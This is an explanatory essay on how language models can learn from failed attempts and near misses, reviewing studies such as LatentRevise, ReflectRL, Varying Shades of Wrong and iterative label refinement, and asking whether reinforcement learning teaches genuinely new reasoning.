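Some frontier tasks can be checked automatically. A proof-checking program can verify a formal proof that nobody knew how to write, and tests can catch many mistakes in a computer program. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the abilities models need for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, but it is harder to use when success is ill-defined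 or slow to confirm. For example, it may take years to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice.

### Why a group of failures teaches nothing

A checker doesn't help if every attempt fails. In the usual form of reinforcement learning with groups of attempts, training weights each attempt by its advantage:

advantage = (score − average score) / (standard deviation + ε).

The average and standard deviation are computed over the group's scores, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

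Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and one of them succeeds. The average score is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the success has an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure about −0.4. If all eight fail, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero, even for a failure that may have had only one small mistake.

Sampling more attempts is an inefficient way to get a correct answer when the model rarely succeeds. If it succeeds once in a thousand tries, eight attempts have a 0.8 percent chance of including a success, and sixteen have a 1.6 percent chance. Such low success rates are common on hard problems. *LatentRevise* (Guo, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave two models 32 attempts at each of about 14,000 competition-style mathematics problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model failed every attempt on 47 percent of the problems, and an 8-billion-parameter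 Qwen3 model did so on 26 percent.

Human graders can produce the same result. If METR's staff had scored the model-designed evaluations by whether they were useful, every score would have been zero.

### Repairing the model's own failures

LatentRevise is a method for turning a failed attempt into a successful one. A language model converts each token it reads into a vector, and the method adjusts these vectors for the first 80 percent of the attempt while leaving the model unchanged. The adjustments make the correct final answer more probable and the attempt's original ending less probable, while keeping the original wording plausible. After ten small adjustments, the model writes a new ending. If the new ending reaches the correct answer, the method converts the vectors back into words and keeps the repaired attempt for training.

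Because the vectors don't have to match real words, the adjustments could encode the answer. To limit this, each adjustment moves a vector part of the way towards a real token's vector. When Guo and colleagues removed this restriction, the trained model solved 3.8 percent of test problems at the first attempt, compared with 18.1 percent when the restriction was in place.

With the paper's settings, the original vectors keep about two-thirds of their weight after ten adjustments. Most of them probably turn back into the original words, including the errors, so the correction has to come in the new ending. That would fit the observation that repaired attempts often contain phrases such as "wait, let me reconsider".

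About 40 percent of the problems the smaller model had always failed yielded at least one success. During reinforcement learning, the method adds a repaired attempt only when every attempt in a group has failed, so that the scores are no longer equal. The table shows the average percentage of problems each model solved on four mathematics tests after training only on problems it had failed 32 times.

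| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B, 1 attempt | Qwen2.5-1.5B, 32 attempts | Qwen3-8B, 1 attempt | Qwen3-8B, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1 | 46.7 | 18.2 | 64.4 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 14.7 | 44.8 | 19.4 | 62.8 |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 17.7 | 50.7 | 21.0 | 58.9 |
| Imitation of repaired attempts | 17.6 | 50.5 | 21.3 | 64.5 |
| GRPO, groups of 8, with repaired attempts | 18.1 | 53.5 | 22.6 | 65.1 |

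Repairing failures did better than doubling the number of attempts, and for the smaller model it took 7.2 hours of training instead of 9.6. But with a single attempt, the advantage was only 0.4 and 1.6 points, and it was similar when the models trained on all 14,000 problems.

Most of the improvement came from training towards the correct answer. Without the term that pulls the model towards that answer, the smaller model solved only 39.6 percent of problems within 32 attempts, fewer than before training. Without the term that pushes the model away from the failed ending, it still solved 50.5 percent. The contrast with the failure therefore added about 3 points, which on three of the four tests was a difference of one problem.

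The method needs the correct final answer but not a solution. Most methods for repairing wrong answers require more, but this requirement still rules out many frontier tasks, including some that have a checker. A program that checks formal proofs can verify a finished proof, but it doesn't supply a final answer to adjust an attempt toward. Even when there is an answer, a repaired attempt can reach it through unsound reasoning.

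### Borrowing failures from a stronger model

In *ReflectRL*, Bi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 69,000 wrong solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model than the one they trained, to mathematics problems. During training, the prompts for some attempts in each group include one of these solutions and an instruction to find the errors and solve the problem correctly. The other prompts contain only the problem. The share of prompts with a wrong solution gradually falls to zero, because the model won't have this help after training.

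A checker scores both kinds of attempt against the reference answer. If repairing DeepSeek-R1's solution is easier than starting from scratch, some groups that would have contained only failures now contain a success.

On six mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 19.0 before training, 37.0 after ordinary GRPO and 42.4 after ReflectRL. More than half of ReflectRL's 5.4-point advantage over GRPO came from one test, Minerva, where the model scored 37.5 with ReflectRL and 19.1 with GRPO. On the other five tests, the average advantage was 2.9 points.

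Bi and colleagues also report an increase from 22.5 percent with ordinary GRPO to 65.4 percent on ARC's science questions, which they attribute to general reasoning skills. But guessing among four options would give about 25 percent, slightly more than the model trained with ordinary GRPO scored. That model may have known many of the answers and failed to give them in the required form, in which case some of the increase has little to do with reasoning.

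Bi and colleagues measured how much a failed solution in the prompt raised a model's accuracy on the same problem, and found that the source of the failure mattered a great deal. DeepSeek-R1's failures helped the most, while the model's own helped only a little. Failures by weaker models made accuracy worse than having no solution in the prompt, as did DeepSeek-R1's failures on unrelated problems. According to a model that grades individual steps, DeepSeek-R1's solutions contained more sound reasoning before a localized error, which made them closer to near misses. The sound opening and the error both contributed to the benefit.

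The team also tried putting correct expert solutions in the prompt. Training improved faster at first but later collapsed, whereas training with the failures stayed stable. Near misses worked better than correct examples in the same role, perhaps because the model can copy a correct solution but has to reason to repair a wrong one. But this comparison only covers what the model reads before answering, so it doesn't show that a wrong solution is better to imitate.

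ReflectRL needs both the reference answer and a stronger model. A developer training the strongest available model has no stronger one to supply failures and would have to use the model's own, which helped little in this experiment.

Both methods look for a way to get from a failure to a success and use the checker to confirm it, and neither ranks wrong answers. Without a checker, developers have to compare the failures themselves or have a model do it.

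### How well models rank wrong answers

In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can tell which of two wrong answers is less wrong. They chose four tasks on which they could estimate the degree of error. In a "knowledge crossword", a model fills three blanks in a set of linked facts, and an answer with two correct blanks is less wrong than an answer with one. In finding the shortest path through a network, a slightly longer path is less wrong than a much longer one. For biographies, they estimated the share of statements that Wikipedia supported, and for commonsense questions they used another model's plausibility scores.

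Llama-3-8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o each answered the questions ten times. The team removed the correct answers and had the same three models rank the rest without access to the estimates. The table shows how often several methods agreed with the estimated order; guessing would agree 50 percent of the time.

| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Prefer the longer answer | 48.9% |
| GPT-4o compares two answers | 56.2% |
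| GPT-4o compares them in both orders, keeping only consistent verdicts | 62.4% |
| GPT-4o scores each answer, keeping the half of the pairs with the largest score gaps | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o scores each answer, keeping the tenth with the largest score gaps | 70.9% |

The average across all methods and models was 55.3 percent. The order in which a model saw the answers caused much of the problem. When the researchers swapped the answers, GPT-4o gave the same verdict on 60 percent of the pairs and GPT-3.5 on only 13 percent.

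These models are old, and current ones would surely do better on the same questions, but two patterns are worrying for frontier tasks. Models that were better at a task also tended to be better at ranking wrong answers to it, so a judge is likely to be least reliable on the tasks it can't do. GPT-4o's best method also lost about a quarter of its accuracy on harder problems, which included chess puzzles and more difficult network problems.

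GPT-4o was also bad at ranking its own wrong answers. It agreed with the estimates on only 52 percent of them, averaged over the four tasks, even when it kept just the largest score gaps. Llama-3-8B, a much weaker model, reached 65 percent on GPT-4o's answers. The crossword figures vary widely, probably because GPT-4o made few mistakes there, so the exact difference between the two models means little. Still, a developer shouldn't assume the strongest model is the best judge of its own failures.

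Near misses were the hardest to rank. In a separate test on the crossword, the models chose the better answer 69.6 percent of the time when it had three more correct blanks than the other, 63.6 percent when it had two more, and 51.8 percent when it had one more. The test included fully correct answers, and the models preferred these to answers with a single wrong blank only 53.3 percent of the time, which is barely above chance.

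The filter that produced the 70.9 percent figure has the same limitation. It makes the order more reliable by keeping only the tenth of the pairs in which the judge finds the largest difference.

### What training on those rankings did

Yao and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B with DPO, using 4,000 pairs of its own answers in each run. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training. A biography counts as correct if more than 90 percent of its statements are supported.

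| Pairs used for training | Crossword | Biographies | Commonsense | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5 | 2.7 | 66.9 | 14.2 |
| Wrong answers in GPT-4o's order, largest score gaps | 58.4 | 7.5 | 68.1 | 29.2 |
| Wrong answers in the estimated order | 57.6 | 10.8 | 68.9 | 18.2 |
| Correct over wrong | 80.5 | – | 69.2 | 15.3 |

The model improved on every task, although this training included no correct answers, and its score on shortest paths doubled. The answers it still got wrong also became less wrong. This is more direct evidence that models can learn from two flawed answers than the evidence from Lee and colleagues' pairs of incorrect solutions, because the chosen solution in those pairs wasn't necessarily better. But the tests were small, with about 60 questions for three of the tasks and 38 for shortest paths.

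It is less clear that the order caused the improvement. The estimated order should be much more accurate than GPT-4o's, yet it produced a slightly smaller gain on average. One explanation is that the team kept only the GPT-4o pairs with the largest score gaps, so the answers in those pairs differed more in quality. Another is that some of the gain didn't depend on which answer was chosen. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, a model improved even after learning to prefer wrong solutions. Training with the order reversed would help to settle this, but Yao and colleagues don't report doing so.

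When correct answers were available, they could be far more useful than rankings of wrong ones. Preferring correct answers to wrong ones raised the crossword score by 25 points, compared with 3 for GPT-4o's ranking of wrong answers. On shortest paths, GPT-4o's ranking did better by about 14 points, but this lead shrank to 3.5 points when the pairs included answers from all three models.

The gains also did not appear on two other tests. The team trained Llama-3-8B in four ways on college science problems from SciBench and medical questions from MedMCQA, for which they had no estimate of how wrong an answer was. Accuracy fell in seven of the eight cases. Both tests have answer keys, although Yao and colleagues describe these as domains without a clear distinction between right and wrong. The problem may instead be that the wrong answers have no meaningful order. Two wrong options in a medical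 question can be equally wrong, and a model that ranks them anyway adds noise.

### When the comparisons are unreliable too

On a frontier task, the answers that a model imitates during SFT may be as unreliable as the comparisons it trains on afterward. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt simulated this in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (2025) by having small models supervise larger ones. In one case, a 2-billion-parameter model wrote solutions to school math problems, and a 7-billion-parameter model learned to imitate them. A classifier based on the small model then compared pairs of the larger model's answers for DPO.

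SFT worked better than one might expect. The larger models outperformed the small ones they imitated, but fell well short of models that had imitated correct answers. DPO then helped little or not at all, and sometimes made the models worse. When the researchers used the answer key to make the comparisons, DPO did improve the models, so the original comparisons were at least part of the problem.

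Ye and colleagues trace the failure to β, the constant in the DPO loss that controls how far a model moves from its reference. With a small β, the model moved far enough to learn the judge's mistakes, and its accuracy fell. A large β prevented that but also kept the model close to the flawed version it started from. Only a narrow range of values improved the model.

This may not contradict delta learning, which worked even though many of its labels were wrong. Delta learning gets its quality gap from the difference in size between two models. Ye and colleagues' pairs came from a single model, so the gaps were probably smaller, and a weak judge had to find them. The judge had also been trained to distinguish reference answers from a small model's output. It may have learned to recognize how the reference answers were written, which would be little help in comparing two answers by the same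 model.

Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the comparisons to improve the answers that the model imitates. It works in rounds:

1. Split the training questions in half, and train one model on each half.
2. Have each model answer the questions it did not train on.
3. Have the judge compare each new answer with the existing one, and replace the existing answer if the new one wins. At most 15 percent of the answers change in a round.
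4. Train a fresh model to imitate the updated answers.

Each round starts from a fresh model, so the last version's errors can affect the new one only through the data. With the same kind of unreliable judge, this method beat DPO in all four simulated settings, which covered mathematics, database code and safe responses to instructions. Replacing answers without comparing them made the models worse, so even an unreliable judge's comparisons helped.

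Ye and colleagues argue that the data improve as long as the judge picks the better answer more than half the time, but the new answers must also be about as good as the old ones, or the judge must be more accurate. Suppose that in 100 questions, only the new answer is right in 15 cases and only the old one in another 15. A judge who is right 60 percent of the time gains 9 correct answers and loses 6. If only the new answer is right in 10 cases and only the old one in 20, the same judge gains 6 and loses 8.

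The team repeated the experiment with people. Workers had one or two minutes to write each of 1,000 answers to everyday instructions, and 30 to 60 seconds for each comparison. One worker explained a "random forest", a machine-learning method, as a forest that nobody had mapped, and another chose the model's correct explanation. Label refinement again did better than DPO over two rounds. But the results looked most like the simulations with reliable comparisons, so the workers were probably good judges despite the time limit. The experiment is weaker evidence about tasks where people can't tell which answer is better.

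Label refinement has another problem on frontier tasks, where both answers will usually be wrong. It can replace a bad answer with a less bad one, but it still trains the model to imitate the remaining errors.

### Is ranking easier than answering?

The random forest example shows why many researchers expect comparisons to remain useful after people can no longer write good answers. A reader can often recognize the better explanation without being able to write it. The judge also doesn't need to be right every time. If a judge is 70.9 percent accurate and its errors are random, correct labels clearly outnumber wrong ones, and more pairs will strengthen the signal.

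But this advantage shrinks as the answers get closer. For crosswords that differed by one blank, 51.8 percent of the labels were correct, so correct labels outnumbered wrong ones by fewer than 4 in every 100. About 28 such pairs would give the same net training signal as one pair known to be labeled correctly.

A judge's errors are also likely to be systematic, because a subtle flaw that looks right once will tend to look right every time. In Di and colleagues' work, the reward model scored plausible wrong solutions slightly above the correct ones. More labels from such a judge would only reinforce the mistake. If the judge accepts the same false lemma as the model in training, for example, it can't penalize proofs for using it.

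Ranking is therefore easier than answering when one answer is clearly better, but there is much less reason to think it is easier for near misses. This puts two of the conditions for learning from contrast in conflict. The closer two answers are, the more precisely their difference can isolate an error, but the harder they are for a judge to rank correctly.

A developer could avoid the conflict by taking the best available attempt at a frontier task and deliberately inserting an error, as Xu and colleagues did with correct solutions in RISE. Nobody would then have to judge which answer was better, provided that the change made the attempt worse. But the original attempt could still be wrong, and the model would learn to avoid only the errors that someone knew how to insert.

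A rubric, which is a list of specific requirements that a judge marks separately, might also help to distinguish answers that seem equally good overall. Yao and colleagues' estimate for biographies is similar, since it checks individual statements and calculates the share that are supported. It can detect one extra false statement in a long text that a general impression would miss. But it relies on Wikipedia to determine which statements are true, and a rubric for new research would need someone to know in advance what could go wrong. Counting the items can also mislead, because a proof that meets nine out of ten requirements is worthless if the tenth is that its main lemma is true.

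The forum post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a common argument that only time and real-world impact can show how good a research idea was, because even peer review often can't. On this view, neither model judges nor human preferences can teach a model research taste. Early comparisons can still be useful, though. A reviewer can see that a proposed experiment lacks a control group, and a model could learn from a pair of proposals in which only the rejected one has that fault. The argument is much stronger for two competent proposals whose value depends on results that nobody has yet.

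## New concepts, or knowledge the model already had?

A model that improves after training on near misses may not have learned a new concept, even if the judge is reliable. Winston's program started with no description of an arch, so its final description came entirely from the examples. A language model has already been trained on much of the internet, and near misses may only help it use what it learned there. Hamdan and Yuret think this happened with their science questions. Such an improvement is still useful, but it doesn't show that near misses taught the model something correct examples could not.

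### What would show that a concept is new

Suppose a model expands 3(x − 2) as 3x − 2, but writes 3x − 6 after training on near misses. If the training taught it the rule for expanding brackets, it should also correctly expand brackets it has never seen. For the rule to be new to the model, the original model must have been unable to do this, even with many attempts or in another format, such as a choice between 3x − 6 and 3x − 2. For the near misses to have been necessary, the same amount of training on correct solutions must fail to teach the rule.

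A model can go beyond its training data without learning a new concept. The model trained on examples with two or three headings wrote 81 per answer, but it already knew how to write a heading.

It is also hard to prove that a model was unable to do something. If it fails 256 independent attempts, its success rate could still be as high as 1.2 percent (at 95 percent confidence). After 1,000 failures, the limit is 0.3 percent. A user would rarely see a success at such a low rate, but reinforcement learning over many thousands of attempts could find the successes and make them common.

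### Right answers behind wrong ones

*The Shape of Wisdom* found that models can often recognize a right answer that they failed to produce. The questions were about facts such as a person's citizenship or an athlete's sport. To count as recognizing the answer, a model had to pick it from four options in at least three of four orderings, which would happen about 5 percent of the time by guessing.

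| Model | Wrong answers for which the model picked the right option |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6% |

More than half of the three larger models' errors were on questions they could answer in another format. Training could correct many of these errors without adding knowledge. The smallest model did barely better than chance, so either it mostly lacked the knowledge or it couldn't handle multiple choice.

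The 60 percent may overstate what Llama-3.1-8B knew, because a model can pick the right option by ruling out the others. A Spanish-sounding name might be enough to choose Argentina over Japan. But the model's internal state gives some further evidence that it knew the answers. The study averaged the states for all questions that a model answered with "Argentina", did the same for other answers, and ranked these averages by how close they were to the state for each new question. For errors where the model later picked the right option, the right answer typically ranked first or second among the 10 to 24 candidates, compared with between fourth and eighth for other errors.

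A model can also know an answer that it never gives in many attempts. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) had three models answer each of about 1,700 factual questions 1,000 times. They trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal state whether an answer was correct. For 9 percent of the questions, the model never produced the right answer, but the classifier ranked it above every wrong one.

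A hint can reveal such knowledge without a classifier. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) gives the model the first token of the right answer and tests whether it can complete the rest. As a control, it does the same with the first tokens of similar wrong answers. Larger models seem to have even more knowledge that they fail to use. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) estimates that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts in its benchmark. The models often failed to recall these facts, but they recovered many of them by reasoning before answering.

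All of this evidence concerns facts. A model can store the name of a book's author, but to use a concept it has to apply a rule to new cases. To test whether a model already had a reasoning ability, researchers have mostly given it repeated attempts at the same problem.

### Can reinforcement learning extend what a model can do?

Reinforcement learning with a checker is also a form of learning from contrast. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether this training lets a model solve problems it previously couldn't. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of many attempts succeeded.

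This measure can fall while ordinary accuracy rises, as in this invented example with two problems.

| | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | Average solved, 1 attempt | Average solved, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 1% | 1% | 92% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

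Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Researchers read the original model's successful attempts at the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems. The pattern also appeared in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass all the tests by luck.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions solved more problems than the original model, no matter how many attempts each was given. In this case, examples considered good extended a model's abilities, while the contrast in reinforcement learning did not. But the examples came from a much stronger model, and reinforcement learning used only the model's own attempts, so either the method or the source of the data could explain the difference.

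### Problems gained and problems lost

Several replies in 2026 argue that training produces real gains that the total doesn't show. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during training with a checker, usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Some problems that the original model had failed 256 times became solvable, but more stopped being solvable.

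Part of the gain may be chance. If a model solves a problem in 0.2 percent of attempts, it has a 60 percent chance of failing 256 times in a row, and then a 40 percent chance of solving the problem in the next 256 attempts without any training. Better evidence comes from a training run that used only problems the model had failed in all eight attempts. That run raised the total above the original model's on difficult tests.

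The losses seem to occur mostly on problems that a model solves only occasionally. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore recommends keeping the model close to its original behaviour on those problems.

In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) reproduced both effects in a small image classifier. They first trained it on labelled images in which some classes were much rarer than others, then rewarded it for naming the right class. When the second stage concentrated on the rare classes, the share of images the model could classify correctly within several attempts rose at first, then fell as it forgot the common classes. Forgetting can therefore hide a real gain. However, the model had already seen the rare classes in the first stage, and no comparison group continued training on correct labels.

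The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model it starts from. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), SFT on correct solutions greatly increased the share of problems a model solved within 32 attempts, and reinforcement learning afterwards slightly reduced it. When reinforcement learning started directly from the pretrained model, this share rose. Correct examples and contrast could apparently produce some of the same gains, in which case those gains would appear in whichever training comes first.

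*Ring-Zero* (2026) trained a model with a trillion parameters. The share of problems the model solved within 1,024 attempts rose early and then levelled off, while its accuracy with one attempt kept rising. The paper describes the early gains as the discovery of reasoning patterns that were "dormant" after pretraining, which sounds more like knowledge the model already had than a new concept. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a more sceptical conclusion, that reinforcement learning changed what models wrote without changing how they internally represented arithmetic errors.

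### A curriculum at the edge of a model's ability

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to extend a model's abilities by choosing its training problems more carefully. Their method has three rounds, each with three steps:

1. The model attempts every training problem up to 256 times, which sorts the problems from easy to unsolved.
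2. A teacher model writes solutions to 20 to 43 problems that the model solved only after many attempts or not at all. The model learns to imitate these solutions.
3. The model trains with ordinary reinforcement learning on a range of problems chosen for their difficulty.

Imitation is meant to make possible some successes for reinforcement learning to reinforce. Across five models and three mathematics tests, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it fell by an average of 0.5 points, but the change ranged from a 15-point loss for one model to a 14-point gain for another.

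The paper's tables give different values for three of the scores, and using the lower values would reduce the average gain to about 7.8 points. Some starting scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, already a reasoning model, solved only 15.2 percent of the MATH500 problems on its first attempt, while the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 49.8 percent. If a length limit or a required format lowered the reasoning model's score, part of its gain could come from learning to finish its answers properly.

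Cai and colleagues also report that 226 of 538 previously unsolved cases became solvable, where a case is one model on one problem. By the end, 350 cases were unsolved, so about 38 previously solvable cases had become unsolved. Chance may explain some of the changes in both directions, but it doesn't easily explain why far more cases became solvable than stopped being solvable.

The study is good evidence that a model can be trained beyond its earlier limit, but it doesn't show that contrast was responsible, mainly because the method adds correct solutions as well as changing the reinforcement learning. The study had no group that imitated the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning, which would have shown how much those solutions contributed. A few dozen examples per round seem too few to teach much mathematics, but they could teach a useful habit, since the teacher was told to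 include a check halfway through and a second approach.

### Combining old skills into new ones

A cleaner test is to teach a model two skills separately and see whether it learns to combine them. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine skills, and that this ability carried over to another task if the model already had that task's basic skills. They found neither effect from next-token training on the same data.

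Other studies disagree about how much a model needs to see first:

- *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills strengthened each skill, but rarely enabled models to combine them.
- *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) had more success with programs, where combining skills can mean merging two pieces of code. But problems that required a new kind of solution remained almost entirely unsolved.
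- In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning improved long chains of algebra problems only if the model had first imitated correct two-part examples. Without them, it brought no improvement.
- *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) used puzzles that apply four text operations in a row. Imitating correct combinations brought accuracy to about 40 percent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50 percent. Reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3 percent with twice the training budget.

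In the last two studies, the models first succeeded by learning from correct examples, and contrast then made those successes more reliable or extended them to harder cases. Yuan and colleagues' result is the exception, but their model had been pretrained on a lot of ordinary text, which may already have taught it something about combining steps.

### The closest controlled test

To rule out such prior knowledge, researchers can train a model from scratch. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) does this with an invented language of 20 letters. Its rules replace strings of letters with single letters. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". In pretraining, the model saw only single steps like these, in long random sequences. It then had to reduce words to one letter.

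Answers could be at most 256 tokens long. Solutions to harder problems were too long to write out step by step within that limit, so the model needed shortcuts, such as going directly from "bae" to "a". The pretraining data contained no shortcuts. The researchers gave the pretrained model 1,024 attempts at each of 16 problems at five levels of difficulty, and it solved 10, 3, 1, 0 and 0 of them.

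They then trained the model on the same prompts in two ways, by imitating only its successful attempts and by using GRPO on both successes and failures. Imitation was faster at first but soon stopped improving, while GRPO kept improving and gained its largest lead on the hardest problems. The GRPO-trained model learned many valid shortcuts, whereas the imitating model produced many invalid ones.

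The difference comes from bad steps inside successful attempts. Suppose two of four attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one success and both failures. Imitation trains the model to repeat that shortcut, since it is in half of the examples. For GRPO, the direction of the push depends on

(share of successes with the step) − (share of failures with the step),

which is ½ − 1 = −½, so the step becomes less probable. This works even when no two attempts differ only at that step.

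This is the closest test so far of whether contrast can teach something that correct answers do not. However, the scoring counted an attempt as successful if its final letter was correct, even if some steps were invalid. A model that jumped to a random letter would have a 5 percent chance of being right on each attempt, and a 56 percent chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts. Such guesses could inflate both methods' scores, but they probably don't explain GRPO's lead, because the imitating model took more invalid steps.

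A second experiment avoided this problem by checking every step. Abdulsalam and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B to simplify logical circuits one gate at a time, using made-up symbols so that it could not simply rely on the usual names of the gates. After GRPO, it solved 57 of 160 problems that were too long to solve step by step, within 16 attempts each. Before GRPO, it had rarely solved any of them in 1,024. The table shows where it applied four shortcuts on new circuits. ("Xor" means that exactly one of the two inputs is true, so "Y xor Y" is always false.)

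| Shortcut | Needed during GRPO | Correct uses |
|---|---|---|
| X xor (Y xor Y) = X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X and (Y xor not Y) = X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X or (Y xor Y) = X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X and Y) or X = X | No | 0 of 11 |

The model applied what it had learned to new variables and to one similar shortcut, but not to a shortcut with a different structure. This experiment had no group trained only on successes.

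It is debatable whether these shortcuts are new concepts. The models already knew the individual steps and learned to perform several at once. With a higher length limit, they might have solved many of the problems without shortcuts. The shortcuts also depended on pretraining. When the invented language's pretraining data contained fewer sequences of consecutive reductions, GRPO never reliably produced shortcuts, even if the total number of reductions was similar to that in a successful training run.

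The comparison also doesn't show that correct examples cannot teach the shortcuts. The imitating model learned from its own flawed successes, and the study didn't test imitation of expert solutions with valid shortcuts. Abdulsalam and colleagues also prove that with unlimited fresh attempts and very small updates, imitating successes would move the model in the same direction as reinforcement learning, because reinforcing successes already takes probability away from failures. In practice, each update uses only a few attempts, and the failures help the model distinguish useful steps from accidental ones. This supports the claim that contrast is more efficient, but not that it teaches what correct examples cannot.

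### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies meets all the conditions for a new concept, and none trains on pairs that differ by a single error. An invented language would suit a study that does both. Researchers could add a hidden condition to one of the language's rules, for example that "ae" becomes "c" only in words without a "z", and keep every case that depends on the condition out of pretraining. Before further training, the model should do no better than chance on such cases, even with many attempts, multiple-choice options or a hint.

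Copies of the model would then train on the same number of answers, with the same number of updates:

| Group | Training answers |
|---|---|
| Correct examples | Varied correct solutions from an expert |
| Near misses | Fewer correct solutions, each paired with a copy that breaks only the hidden condition |
| Other errors | The same correct solutions, paired with copies that contain an unrelated error |
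| Random labels | The near-miss pairs, with the chosen answer picked at random |
| Two wrong answers | Pairs that share an unrelated error, where only the rejected answer also breaks the condition |

Comparing the first two groups would answer the main question, especially if the researchers kept adding examples. If the group trained on correct examples eventually caught up, near misses would only be more efficient. If it levelled off below the near-miss group, however many examples it saw, near misses would have taught the model something that correct examples did not. The researchers would have to repeat this with models pretrained in different ways, because a learner's bias can determine whether correct examples are enough.

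The last group matters most for frontier tasks. If that group learned the condition, then a model could acquire a new concept without seeing a fully correct answer, but someone would still have to know which of the two wrong answers was better.
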